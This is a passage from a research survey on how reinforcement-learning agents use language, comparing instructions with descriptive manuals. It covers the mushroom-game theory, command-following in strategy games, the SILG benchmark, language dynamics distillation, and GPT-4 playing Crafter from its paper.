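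Park and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. A recording usually has a single instruction for its whole length, so the words stay the same while the robot approaches, grasps and carries the object. The researchers wrote new instructions for separate segments of 43,771 recordings, describing how the robot moves in each segment, and retrained all five models.

The arm then moved in the recommended direction much more often. When each corrected attempt was compared with its reversed counterpart, the corrected one went further in the direction the correction specified in about 84% of cases, up from about 53% with the usual instructions, where 50% is chance. The effect on success was smaller and varied between models. When a second model gave the robot constant step-by-step guidance during a task, average success fell by 13 points with the usual training and by 2 points with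 training on the detailed instructions. Guidance mostly stopped harming the retrained models, but it didn't help them much.

Many of these tasks don't need the guidance, so Park and colleagues built SIMPLER-IN, in which the instruction tells the robot something it can't see. In one task, a transparent barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction mentions the barrier and says which side to approach from. The two sides are equally likely, so the instruction provides 1 bit of information. Every successful attempt, including those by the retrained models, passed over the barrier.

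In the other two tasks, the instruction specifies which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on. When the retrained models completed these tasks, they followed the instruction 35% and 44% of the time, no better than chance. The detailed training instructions mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned the parts of an object.

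## When an instruction helps more than a description

Even if an agent understands every sentence, the person talking to it still has to choose between instructions and descriptions. Sumers and colleagues worked out when each is better in a deliberately simple setting, where a guide helps a tourist pick mushrooms. Their "descriptions" are about rewards, such as how much the colour green is worth, not how the world works.

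### The mushroom game

A mushroom is green, red or blue, and it is spotted, solid or striped. That makes nine kinds, and picking each kind is one action. The reward is linear in the six features:

R(a, w) = w · φ(a)

φ(a) is a list of six zeros and ones that records which features mushroom a has, and w lists the value of each feature. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth 1, solid 0 and striped −1. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth 3 and a striped blue one −3.

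Each state is a patch of three different mushrooms, and the tourist picks one. There are 84 possible patches. The guide knows the values and can see the first patch, but can pass on only one sentence.

A *literal listener* takes this sentence at face value. If it is told to "take the spotted red mushroom", it takes one wherever it finds one and picks at random in all other patches. When it is told that "green is worth 2", it discards every list of values in which green isn't worth 2, averages over the rest, and nearly always picks the mushroom with the highest expected reward. Features the guide didn't mention all average 0, so that mushroom is a green one if the patch has any.

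### Where the description overtakes the instruction

A sentence has a present value P, which is the expected reward in the patch the guide can see, and a future value F, which is the expected reward averaged over all 84 patches. If the tourist visits H patches, of which the guide sees only the first, the average reward per patch is

U = (1/H) P + (1 − 1/H) F

H, the horizon, measures how much the agent has to do on its own. When H is 1, only the visible patch counts. As H grows, nearly all the weight moves to F.

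Let P_i and F_i be the values of an instruction, and P_d and F_d those of a description. Setting the two averages equal and multiplying by H gives

P_i + (H − 1) F_i = P_d + (H − 1) F_d

H* = 1 + (P_i − P_d) / (F_d − F_i)

For example, let P_i = 2, P_d = 1, F_i = 0.2 and F_d = 0.6, which are made-up numbers. Then H* = 1 + 1/0.4 = 3.5, so the guide should give the instruction to a tourist who visits up to three patches and the description to one who visits four or more. The formula assumes that the instruction is better now and the description is better later. If one sentence is better both now and later, the horizon makes no difference.

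The future value of an instruction can also be calculated from the rules of the game. A particular kind of mushroom, worth r, is in a third of all patches. In the others the tourist picks at random and gets −r/8 on average, because the rewards of the nine kinds add up to 0. The future value of the instruction is therefore r/3 − (2/3)(r/8) = r/4. The best kind, spotted green, is worth 3, so an instruction to pick it has a future value of only 0.75. The description "green is worth 2" has a future value of about 1.28, and a tourist who always picked the best mushroom in each patch would average 1.75.

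Suppose the visible patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, and a striped red one and a spotted blue one worth −1 each. For the instruction to take the spotted red one, P_i = 1 and F_i = 0.25. The sentence about green doesn't help in this patch because nothing in it is green, so P_d is the average of the three values, −0.33. This gives H* ≈ 2.3, so a tourist who visits at least three patches does better with the sentence about green.

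In the simulations, descriptions did nearly as well as instructions even when H was 1, because with three mushrooms there is often a description that singles out the best one. Instructions had a clearer advantage at short horizons when the patches had more mushrooms.

### Inferring values from the choice of sentence

A tourist told to take the spotted red mushroom can learn more than the literal listener does. A helpful guide would have named a different mushroom if it were better, so the features of this one are probably worth more than those of its neighbours. Sumers and colleagues turned this reasoning into a *pragmatic listener*. It assumes that a guide with values w, who sees patch s, chooses sentence u with probability

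S(u | w, s, H) ∝ exp(β U)

where a larger β means a guide who chooses the best sentence more reliably. It then applies Bayes' rule:

L(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S(u | w, s, H) P(H) P(w)

The listener sums over horizons because it doesn't know how far ahead the guide was thinking, but whether the guide gives an instruction or a description is a clue. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that guides give an instruction 80% of the time when H is 1 and 20% when H is 4, and that both horizons are equally likely. After an instruction, the probability that the guide was thinking only of this patch is 80%. The listener should then conclude that the mushroom is the best of these three, without assuming that it is good in general.

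### What people told the tourists

The researchers tested the theory on 99 people, who each acted as guides for 28 tourists. Some tourists visited only the visible patch (H = 1), and others went on to one or three more (H = 2 or 4). The guides chose from menus with 9 instructions and 16 descriptions, and sent 2,772 sentences in total. As the theory predicts, they preferred instructions when H was 1 and descriptions when it was 2 or 4.

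The sentences then went to several simulated listeners. In one test, each listener used what it had learned from a sentence to pick from all 84 patches. In the other, each listener made 25 choices and also learned from the rewards. It used Thompson sampling, which draws a list of values at random from the listener's current beliefs, picks the best mushroom according to that list, and updates the beliefs after the reward. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice.

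| Listener | Average reward per patch | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence, learns from reward alone | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |

Interpreting a single sentence literally reduced regret by 16%, and the best pragmatic listener reduced it by 22%. The literal listener learned quickly at first, but it had to keep obeying its instruction, and 57% of the instructions named a mushroom that wasn't the best kind overall. A listener told to take solid green mushrooms kept taking them even after its experience suggested that spotted green ones were worth more.

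Nearly all of the benefit of pragmatic inference came from instructions. For the listener that infers H, it raised the average reward from an instruction by 0.42 and lowered the reward from a description by 0.07. The reward from descriptions fell because the theory assumes that guides exaggerate if this leads to better choices, so the listener treats "spotted is worth 1" as possibly meaning 2, but people almost always gave the true value. A listener that took descriptions literally and drew inferences only from instructions would have averaged about 0.97.

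### What the game leaves out

The instructions in this game are unusually narrow, since each names one of nine kinds of mushroom. The guide can't say "take any green mushroom". A listener who followed that instruction would average about 1.29 per patch, almost the same as one told that green is worth 2. Descriptions therefore have an advantage over long horizons because they cover more situations, which a broader instruction can also do.

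In other ways the game makes descriptions look better than they might be elsewhere. The tourist makes one choice at each patch, and that choice doesn't affect the next patch, so a tourist who knows the values has nothing to plan. An agent in MESSENGER that knows which entity is the goal still has to reach it safely. If it plans badly, F_d falls and H* rises. The listener also knows what every word means from the start, while most of the agents in earlier sections had to learn this from reward. The game's descriptions concern only rewards, so the results don't carry over directly to descriptions of dynamics, which can remain useful when the goal changes.

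Choosing from a menu also makes every action equally easy to name. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 teachers wrote freely to learners who steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. There were 124 possible combinations of objects to collect. Descriptions, such as "I think Yellow is bad", appeared in 34% of rounds, and statements of what the learner should have done in only 6%. Most rounds contained simple praise or criticism. The researchers point out that it is harder to spell out the best route than to describe good features. The messages also came after each round, and the next round had new objects, so an instruction had no immediate use.

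### Obeying a command that loses the game

The mushroom guide knows more than the tourist, but when the agent knows more than the person instructing it, an instruction can be worse than saying nothing. Xu, Wang and Wu (2022) studied this problem in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, using MiniRTS, a small strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy the enemy's base. Its seven types of unit beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers wanted an agent that plays to win but obeys even a harmful command, such as "retreat" when only a few enemies are left.

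Reinforcement learning alone doesn't produce such an agent. It is hard to write a reward for obeying "attack" or "defend", and if the only reward is for winning, an agent that receives bad commands learns to ignore them. Imitation alone doesn't work well either, because the human examples are poor. In them, one person gave commands and another controlled the units, and these pairs won only 47% of their games against weak opponents.

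Xu, Wang and Wu therefore maximise the expected game reward when the agent has no command, subject to a limit on how far it departs from people's behaviour when it has one:

E_D[ −log π(a | o, c) ] ≤ δ

D is the set of human recordings, c is the command, and the left-hand side is the usual imitation loss. The limit δ leaves the agent some room to improve on the people it imitates.

Their algorithm, RED, starts from a policy trained by imitation and alternates between two phases. In one, the agent plays without commands and learns to win by reinforcement. In the other, it imitates the human recordings, with their commands, and an equal number of its own winning games. The agent could satisfy the objective with two unrelated policies, one for when it has a command and one for when it doesn't. The researchers rely on both using the same network, so that skills learned while playing without commands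 also improve how the agent carries out commands.

The table compares win rates for RED, for an agent trained only to win after the initial imitation, and for a combination of two separate policies:

| Commands in the test | Trained only to win | Two separate policies | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good commands from a script | 89.3% | 78.7% | 92.6% |
| None | 57.5% | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| Random commands | 53.3% | 12.3% | 29.8% |
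| Commands like those people gave | 43.6% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| Deliberately bad commands | 15.9% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

RED did better than the separate policies whenever it had a command, so some skill carried over. Its actions differed most from the people's when the command was to attack or defend, which leaves many decisions open, and hardly at all when the command was to mine or stop.

Good commands raised RED's win rate by 35 points, and human-like ones lowered it by 47. If a commander gave good commands in some games and human-like ones in the rest, RED would need good commands in about 57% of games to do as well as it does without commands. The script could give good commands because it saw the true state of the game, including what the player can't see.

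The agent trained only to win complicates the case for RED. Xu, Wang and Wu class it as ignoring commands, but good commands raised its win rate by 32 points, presumably because it kept some obedience from its initial imitation training. Human-like commands also hurt it far less than they hurt RED. Given the same mix of commanders, RED would win more often than this agent only if more than about 91% of games had good commands. The case for RED therefore depends on valuing obedience for its own sake.

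People noticed only a modest difference in obedience. Thirty students played with four agents and ranked them by obedience, with 1 as the most obedient. RED's average rank was 2.3, compared with 2.8 for the agent trained only to win. The two agents won about equally often when the students commanded them.

### Commands that seem to succeed

A win rate is an indirect measure of obedience. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, used a similar game, MicroRTS, and gave each command its own test of success. Their 16 commands are symbols instead of sentences, and cover such things as which units to build and whether to attack. The agent learns to win while carrying out each command at least 80% of the time. If its success rate for a command, ρ, falls below this target, training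 puts more weight λ on obeying that command:

λ ← λ + η (0.8 − ρ)

where η is a step size. By the end of training, the success rates were all between 75% and 100%. The researchers then replayed games from the same position with one command changed. After the command to build heavy units, all the new army units were heavy, compared with none under the command to build light ones. But the command to attack didn't move the army forward at all, although the agent had "succeeded" at it 79% of the time in training. The game issued this command only when an army already existed, and by then the agent usually met the test anyway.

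A command that did change the agent's behaviour could decide the game. Against one opponent, the agent won all eight games with light units and lost all eight with heavy units.

Training with commands may still make an agent better at winning. Against the two strongest opponents it had never met, the agent trained with commands won 97% and 34% of games, compared with 55% and 1% for an agent trained without them. Commands fixed for the whole game worked about as well as commands chosen during play, so the benefit didn't come from adapting to the opponent. Each agent was trained only once, so part of the difference could be luck.

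### Instructions that rule out good routes

Instructions can also slow learning when the agent is free to disobey. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, returned to *Montezuma's Revenge* and the extra rewards for following instructions that Goyal and colleagues had used there. They added these rewards to a stronger learner, which also gets a bonus for reaching states it hasn't seen before. Their score is higher the sooner and more often an agent wins:

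| Extra reward for following instructions | Score | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 100% |
| From a trained network | 0.07 | 17% |
| Simulated, only for exact matches | 0.61 | 100% |
| Simulated, also for partial matches | 0.18 | 73% |
| Simulated, steps in any order | 0.05 | 17% |

The trained network often rewarded behaviour that matched only part of an instruction. In the simulation that ignored the order of the steps, the agent kept trying to collect the reward for walking to the door, although it didn't have the key. Even exact rewards gave no clear advantage over none. They did help a learner that lacked the exploration bonus and never succeeded without them. Huang and colleagues attribute earlier successes with this method to such weak baselines.

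The researchers also found that the agent without instructions sometimes jumped straight off a cliff instead of climbing down the ladder, which the instructions recommended. Instructions cover only some of the policies that work, so rewarding the agent for following them steers it away from the others. The researchers speculate that more general text, such as manuals, would exclude fewer good policies, but they didn't test this.

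### Comparisons with the same learner

A direct test would give some agents instructions and others descriptions of the same game, and vary how long each text must stay useful. No study published between 2023 and 2026 seems to have done this for a task with many steps, though a few come close.

*Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) varies the feedback an agent gets in training, but compares comments on past actions with advice about future ones. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, compare "declarative" with "imperative" agents, but they use "imperative" to mean that program code controls the agent's steps.

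The closest is Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, which removes several of the mushroom game's simplifications. People and a computer model learned ten video games, with or without a message from an earlier player. The model represents each possible set of rules as a small program T, and combines its experience E with the message L:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

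This applies the pragmatic listener's reasoning to dynamics as well as rewards. A language model estimates P(L | T) by taking the rules T and computing how likely it would be to write exactly the message L. The model therefore doesn't have to learn what the words mean by playing.

Messages from people reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people, and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. They helped least in games that mainly required quick reactions. About 11% of the messages contained errors, and some did harm. One person and one run of the model were warned about harmless green blocks and avoided them completely for the first three episodes.

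Facts about a game's dynamics appeared in 88% of the messages, but many also stated the aim or gave strategy advice. The model learned more from messages written by another copy of itself, which mostly listed rules and aims, than from messages written by people. Colas and colleagues attribute this partly to people's use of analogies and general strategies, such as "take time to look for safe patterns", which the model can't turn into rules. Both sources helped people about equally. No group received only instructions or only descriptions, so these results don't show at what point one would become more helpful than the other in a game with many steps.

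## What surveys and shared benchmarks show about the two families

Direct comparisons of instructions and descriptions are rare, partly because researchers have paid much more attention to instructions. In their 2019 survey, Luketina and colleagues found more studies of language-conditional learning, where text is part of the task, than of language-assisted learning, where it only helps. They found "only a handful" of papers on learning from unstructured, descriptive text, and discussed three: *Reading to Learn*, the *Civilization II* agent, and work by Narasimhan and colleagues, who gave their agent a description of each entity. They didn't publish a count, so this is an expert impression of the field.

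Luketina and colleagues argued that researchers should work more on naturally occurring text. Wikis, manuals and strategy guides already exist in large numbers, so an agent that could use them would have far more uses than one that needs a new instruction for each task. They acknowledged that such text is harder to learn from, because the agent has to find the useful passage and connect it with what it observes. They expected pretrained language models to help with both. They were also dissatisfied with the instruction studies, most of which used sentences generated from templates.

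Researchers have only partly followed this advice because experimenters who want to prove that an agent is reading need rules that change from game to game, and nobody has written manuals for thousands of variants of one game. Read to Fight Monsters therefore uses text generated from templates, and MESSENGER uses text written by crowd workers.

The imbalance seems to have lasted. Four years after the survey, Lin and colleagues wrote that only a few studies had looked at descriptions of how the world works, and only in simple settings. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still called learning from a set of written tips underexplored. Both teams agree with the survey, though they had some reason to stress the gap because they were introducing methods for such text.

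### Where authors draw the line

Zhong and colleagues sort earlier work by what changes between games, which is the goal in instruction following and the dynamics in manual reading. This rule is hard to apply to *Civilization II*, where neither the goal nor the dynamics changed. They also contrast imperative instructions with text from which the agent has to infer a policy, and the *Civilization II* manual is clearly the second kind. Perhaps because they use both rules, they cite a 2011 paper by Branavan and colleagues once as an example of language specifying the goal and once as an example of the agent inferring a policy.

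Hanjie and colleagues distinguish the two families by how directly the text specifies actions. An instruction such as "move forward five steps" encourages the agent to connect words directly to moves, so what it learns about the words is likely to suit only the kinds of task it trained on. A manual doesn't directly reveal what to do. The distinction is a useful warning about shortcuts, but directness is a matter of degree. "Find the exit" is an instruction, yet it reveals hardly more about the next move than a fact about exits would.

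The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by when language takes effect. Language can define the task before the agent acts, guide the agent's reasoning while it works, or change the agent's weights in training. The first category, called grounding, is divided into goals, states, actions and rewards, which the survey presents as elements of the Markov decision process. The most obvious omission from the tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩ is T, the transition function.

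Descriptions of dynamics therefore have no category of their own. The part about states covers text such as "You are in a room with two doors", but not text about what happens when someone opens a door. The closest match is in the category for guiding reasoning, which includes "distilled rules" that an agent can store from its past attempts. But the agent has to work out those rules from experience, while a manual is written by someone who already knows them.

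The survey's scope partly explains the omission. It covers feedback, and a manual written before the agent acts isn't feedback on its actions. Tayal and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't fully cover work in which language has a more auxiliary role. Still, they summarise the 2019 survey as a study of "language-conditioned policies in text-based environments", which leaves out that survey's language-assisted half.

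Other papers do not clearly separate the two families. *A Survey On Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (2024) treats feedback and instructions as one category, with a subcategory for descriptions and abstractions. *CrafText Benchmark* (2025) lists both Read to Fight Monsters and MESSENGER as instruction-following environments.

### A walkthrough and a scorpion

A walkthrough gives a player the complete route through a game. It is clearly an instruction under the rule of Hanjie and colleagues, because it is tied so closely to action. The rule about what changes between games can't classify it, because the game and its goal are the same every time.

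Luketina and colleagues use the ladder route from *Montezuma's Revenge* to illustrate language-conditional text. But they write that an agent often doesn't need the full instructions to solve the underlying problem, and that tasks with some reward of their own are closer to the language-assisted kind. Which family a task belongs to therefore depends on what earns the reward. Huang and colleagues' agent sometimes jumped off a cliff instead of climbing down the ladder, which was good performance if the aim was to finish the task but bad if the aim was to follow the route.

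"Avoid the scorpion" is harder to classify. Luketina and colleagues call it a constraint on policies and list it separately from goals and from facts such as "scorpions are fast". Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching an exit. It can get there in three steps, passing through the scorpion's cell on the second, or in five steps by a safe route. With γ = 0.9, the safe route has a discounted return of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The short route returns 0.9² = 0.81 if there is no penalty for touching the scorpion, and 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 if the penalty is 1.

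The penalty for touching the scorpion could arise in two ways. If the scorpion stings, touching it reduces the reward by 1 whether or not anyone mentions it. The sentence is then strategy advice, and an agent without it could learn the same thing by getting stung. But if the scorpion is a harmless pet, the user might deduct 1 only after asking the agent to leave it alone. The sentence then changes R and is part of the task, so an agent that only sometimes gets this request has to read it to know which route is better.

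The best route after hearing the sentence is the same in both cases, so neither the wording nor the agent's behaviour shows which kind of text it is. Telling the two kinds apart requires knowing whether the penalty exists without the sentence. In Tayal and colleagues' categories, the request about the pet fits under rewards, while the warning about the sting has no obvious place.

The tightness rule gives yet another answer, that a prohibition is like a manual because it is only loosely tied to action. It excludes one move when the agent is next to the scorpion and none when the agent is far away. In MESSENGER, a sentence that identifies the ferry as a deadly adversary gives the agent much the same information as "avoid the ferry" would. Classifying by grammar would put the two sentences in different families, although an agent should respond to both in the same way.

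### Five environments and one architecture

In 2021, Zhong and colleagues introduced the Symbolic Interactive Language Grounding benchmark (SILG), which gives five existing environments a common interface. It converts everything on the screen to symbols or words, so an agent can concentrate on language instead of vision. Researchers can use SILG to test whether a method developed for one family fails in the other, as it should if the families are as different as their separate literatures suggest.

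| Environment | Text | Average length | Family | New in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read to Fight Monsters | A goal and a document of rules | 31 words | Manual, with an instruction | Rules |
| MESSENGER | Descriptions of the entities | 30 words | Manual | Roles |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | The name of one of three tasks, and game messages | 9 words | Instruction | Dungeon maps |
| ALFWorld, a simulated household | A task, such as putting a clean sponge on a rack, and a list of objects in the room | 100 words | Instruction | Tasks, and in a harder test also room layouts |
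| Touchdown, built from Google Street View | Directions through city streets | 90 words | Instruction | Directions |

The family labels follow Zhong and colleagues, who distinguish environments that have a small, fixed set of dynamics from those where the agent must read a manual to find a policy. Instructions can be harder to read than manuals. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the directions in Touchdown contain about seven references that an agent has to follow, more than the text in either manual game.

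The shared model, the Symbolic Interactive Reader (SIR), keeps the stack of FiLM² layers from txt2π but accepts any number of separate texts. Only the last part of the model differs between environments, because the available actions differ. In the three grid games the model chooses from a fixed list of moves, in ALFWorld it scores more than 50 possible text commands, and in Touchdown it scores the directions it can walk.

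The researchers trained SIR separately in each environment, by reinforcement learning alone. They then added recent techniques one at a time, and finally all together. These are the success rates in the tests, using only the easiest stages of Read to Fight Monsters and MESSENGER:

| Environment | SIR | Best version of SIR | Earlier specialised model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read to Fight Monsters | 88.8% | 99.2% | 83% | 100% |
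| MESSENGER | 0% | 31% | 85% | 100% |
| NetHack | 23.8% | 25.4% | – | 78.1% |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 21.0% | 23.6% | 40% | 100% |
| ALFWorld, new tasks and layouts | 16.0% | 16.6% | 37% | 100% |
| Touchdown | 9.7% | 14.9% | – | 61.5% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the shared architecture, SIR, performs about as well as specialised ones in most environments. The table supports this only for Read to Fight Monsters, the game for which they had designed the FiLM² layer. In MESSENGER the specialised model, EMMA, did far better. In ALFWorld the specialised model also did better, though it had learned from demonstrations, which SIR didn't have. The other two environments had no earlier results to compare with.

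SIR scores 0% in MESSENGER, worse than moving at random, because it memorised which entities carried the message in the training games instead of learning to read the manual. No entity that had the message in training has it in a test game, so SIR always goes to the wrong one.

### Which techniques transferred

The added techniques mostly helped only where their inventors had used them:

- A memory of earlier steps was the exception. It improved results in Read to Fight Monsters, ALFWorld and Touchdown, but didn't help the agent generalise in MESSENGER.
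- A separate view of the cells around the agent helped in NetHack and made little difference elsewhere, probably because SIR already received each cell's position relative to the agent.
- EMMA's attention prevented memorisation in MESSENGER but made learning harder in most other environments, possibly because their text doesn't fully describe each entity.
- The pretrained language model BERT, with its weights frozen, helped in MESSENGER only. The researchers suggest that its general vocabulary was of little use for shamans and goblins.

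The researchers couldn't test every technique in every environment. ALFWorld, for instance, has no agent position or entity symbols, so they couldn't test EMMA's attention there.

These results don't follow the division between the two families. Memory helped with a manual in one game and with instructions in two others. EMMA's attention, designed for one game's manual, didn't help with the other manual. Although both games have manuals, one in which every entity has its own sentence apparently needs different mechanisms from one in which the agent has to combine a goal with two rules.

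SILG also leaves open whether a single trained agent could handle both kinds of text, since each version of SIR learned one environment from scratch. SIR fell far short of human players in every environment except Read to Fight Monsters. Even the expert found Touchdown hard, possibly because the conversion to symbols removes information that the directions mention, such as colour.

### Predicting the next observation

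Zhong, Mu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Policy Learning via Language Dynamics Distillation*, kept the same five environments but changed the training. Their method, LDD, first trains the agent to predict what happens next in recordings of skilled play, so that it begins to learn what the words mean. The recordings contain observations and text but not actions.

Training has three steps:

1. A network δ reads the observations so far, including any text, and predicts the next one. For most environments this means predicting which symbol will occupy each cell of the grid.
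2. The researchers keep a frozen copy of this network as a teacher, and use another copy as the starting point for the policy.
3. The policy learns by reinforcement, with an added penalty if its internal representation f(s) drifts away from the teacher's, f̃(s):

L = L_RL + α ‖f̃(s) − f(s)‖

Here L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and α sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the agent from forgetting what it has learned about the text.

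Despite the method's name, the network learns more than dynamics. It never sees the player's action, so it has to average over what the player might do. If σ is the player's policy, the best possible prediction is

p(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, …, sₜ) = Σₐ σ(a | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a)

which combines the transition function with the behaviour of a skilled player. This may explain why the method suits both families. In Touchdown, the next view depends on which way the walker turns, so the network can predict it better by using the directions. In MESSENGER, a good player walks towards a plane that has the message and away from one that is the enemy, so the network can predict the player's next position better by using the manual.

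Zhong and colleagues compared LDD with four alternatives: learning from scratch, pretraining the network to compress observations, extra rewards for matching the predicted behaviour of experts, and guessing the missing actions so the agent could imitate them. LDD did best in all five environments. In Touchdown it did worse than some alternatives on the training routes but better on new ones, which suggests it memorised less.

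The researchers published learning curves but no table of final scores, and the curves show that the tasks remained difficult. Success rates stayed at roughly 20% or less in Touchdown and about 25% or less in ALFWorld. In MESSENGER, where they used the second stage without the easier first one, even the best average score was below zero.

How easy the recordings are to obtain depends on the environment. For NetHack, the researchers used 100,000 screen recordings of people playing on a public server, and for Touchdown, about 6,500 recordings of human walkers. A planning program with full knowledge of the household supplied the ALFWorld recordings. But for both manual games, the recordings came from agents that had already learned the game through reinforcement learning, so LDD makes a second agent learn faster only after a first has been trained.

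The training method was also used with different models, SIR in three environments, EMMA in MESSENGER and another specialised network in NetHack. Starting from the pretrained weights mattered most in MESSENGER, while the penalty for drifting from the teacher mattered most in Touchdown.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the text mattered by removing some of it from the recordings. They could do this only in NetHack and Touchdown, because in the other environments the text describes the objective. In NetHack they removed messages such as "kitten attacks the bat!" and then the character's statistics as well. In Touchdown they removed automatically generated captions about which objects were on each side. The agents did worse in both cases, even though they had all the text during the reinforcement learning stage.

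Text helped the pretraining, but the researchers removed only messages and captions, which describe the current situation and are neither instructions nor manuals. They kept the street directions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much either family contributes to LDD's success.

### Both kinds of text in one home

HomeGrid, the simulated home in which Lin and colleagues tested their world-model agent Dynalang, comes closer to such a comparison. The agent always gets an instruction, and in some runs it also gets one kind of hint, which may be where objects are, which action opens each bin, or "no, turn around" when it is heading away from its target. The agent could learn all of this without hints, but trying the wrong action on a bin can disable the bin for a while.

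Each kind of hint helped Dynalang, while R2D2, which has no world model, learned to use only the instructions and corrections, which are both closely related to reward. Dynalang also did better than R2D2 with instructions alone, so learning to predict didn't make it worse at following instructions.

Dynalang also outperformed R2D2 at following directions through scans of real homes, but it fell short of specialised methods, many of which learn from demonstrations. These results are the best evidence that one method can work for both families. However, most of the comparisons use two or three training runs, the navigation scores come from the training routes, and Nguyen and Lee found that Dynalang failed in held-out games of MESSENGER.

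### Benchmarks after SILG

Later benchmarks contain both kinds of text but don't let researchers compare them in the same way. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on six games. For MESSENGER, it adds a statement of the objective and some strategy advice to the original descriptions. For the survival game Crafter, the manual is text from the research paper that introduced the game, the kind of naturally occurring text Luketina and colleagues wanted. It is realistically incomplete, omitting how much wood a table needs and how much stone a furnace needs. For Minecraft, the text names a type of landscape to find. But Wu and colleagues call all of this the "manual" and keep it fixed for each game, so researchers can't use the scores to separate the effect of the goal from that of the rules.

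*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination as Read to Fight Monsters on a much larger scale. A language-model agent gets a short office request, such as dealing with the day's unread emails, and a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Each of the 65 tasks changes details of the handbook, such as who can approve a dismissal, so the agent can't rely on a version it remembers. The best of 30 model configurations met every requirement in 36.2% of attempts.

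Many of the handbook's rules are prohibitions, and 28% of the checks test whether the agent did something forbidden. These prohibitions resemble the request about the pet scorpion. The agent can send a forbidden email in the simulated company, but the attempt fails if it does. A long manual can therefore define what counts as success as well as describe the world.

The agents in *DocOS* (2026) operate a computer through windows and buttons, as the Windows help agent did, but they have to find the documentation themselves before acting on it. According to *DocOS*, no earlier benchmark tested this whole process.

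As of December 2026, no benchmark since SILG appears to test the same reinforcement learning method in several environments with instructions and several with manuals. Zhang and colleagues tested Select-to-Act only on Read to Fight Monsters, and Nguyen and Lee tested LED-WM only on versions of MESSENGER. Few techniques transferred between those two games in SILG, so there is little reason to assume that either method would work in the game it wasn't tested on.

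## Whether pretrained language models remove the difference

Most of the agents described so far had to learn from reward what a word like "plane" or "enemy" meant. An agent built on a large language model has already learned such meanings in pretraining. It can also take the goal, the rules and any advice in a single prompt, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that merging these texts made their agent perform worse.

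One view is that pretrained language models remove the difference. If the same network can interpret both the instruction "defeat the Order of the Forest" and a document about which weapons beat which monsters, there is little reason to build separate agents for instructions and manuals. Following instructions and reading manuals would then differ only in what someone has put in the prompt.

The other view is that not knowing the words was only part of the problem. The agent still has to find the passage that matters now, connect it with what it observes, and act on it correctly for perhaps hundreds of steps. Tayal and colleagues argue that a more detailed text doesn't necessarily improve grounding, which depends on whether the agent can map the words precisely enough onto things it can do. These problems affect manuals more than short instructions, so the difference will remain if pretrained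 models don't solve them.

### Playing a game from its research paper

An early test used Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, with 17 actions and 22 achievements. In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play the game using the source text of the paper that introduced it. The researchers say that GPT-4's training data ended before the game came out and that they didn't train the model further.

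The paper was too long for most models of the time, so SPRING uses the language model to filter it one paragraph at a time and keep only the paragraphs the model classifies as helpful for playing. The model then summarizes those paragraphs by extracting helpful facts, objects to seek or avoid, objectives, and the requirements for each action. SPRING includes this summary in the prompt at every step of the game.

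During play, a separate program turns the screen into sentences about the nearest objects, the player's health and the inventory. It recognises objects by comparing the screen with the game's images, so GPT-4 never has to connect the word "tree" with pixels. GPT-4 then answers nine fixed questions, such as what each object provides, whether the last action worked and which subtask comes first, and its final answer is the action. The prompt for each question includes only the earlier answers that the question depends on.

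Crafter's score combines the success rates for all achievements:

S = exp( (1/22) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of games in which the agent unlocks achievement i. The logarithm gives rare achievements more weight. Raising sᵢ from 1 to 11 multiplies 1 + sᵢ by 6, while raising it from 80 to 90 multiplies 1 + sᵢ by only 1.12.

SPRING scored 27.3%, compared with 14.5% for DreamerV3 after a million training steps and 50.5% for human experts. Its average reward, which mostly counts the achievements unlocked in a game, was 12.3, compared with 11.7 for DreamerV3, a difference well within the variation between runs. The paper mainly helped GPT-4 with achievements such as making a stone pickaxe, which require a long chain of steps that trial and error rarely completes. But SPRING never placed a stone, even though that is easy to do by chance, because the paper didn't describe any benefit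 to doing so.

Wu and colleagues also varied the text and the questions, with five runs of each version:

| Version | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Full summary, nine linked questions | 12.3 |
| One rule removed from the summary | 9.4 |
| Only the actions and their requirements | 8.2 |
| No text from the paper | 0.5 |
| Full summary, nine questions in a plain list | 4.3 |
| Full summary, only the question of what to do | 2.4 |
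| Full summary, nine linked questions, GPT-3.5 | 3.3 |
| Random actions | 2.1 |

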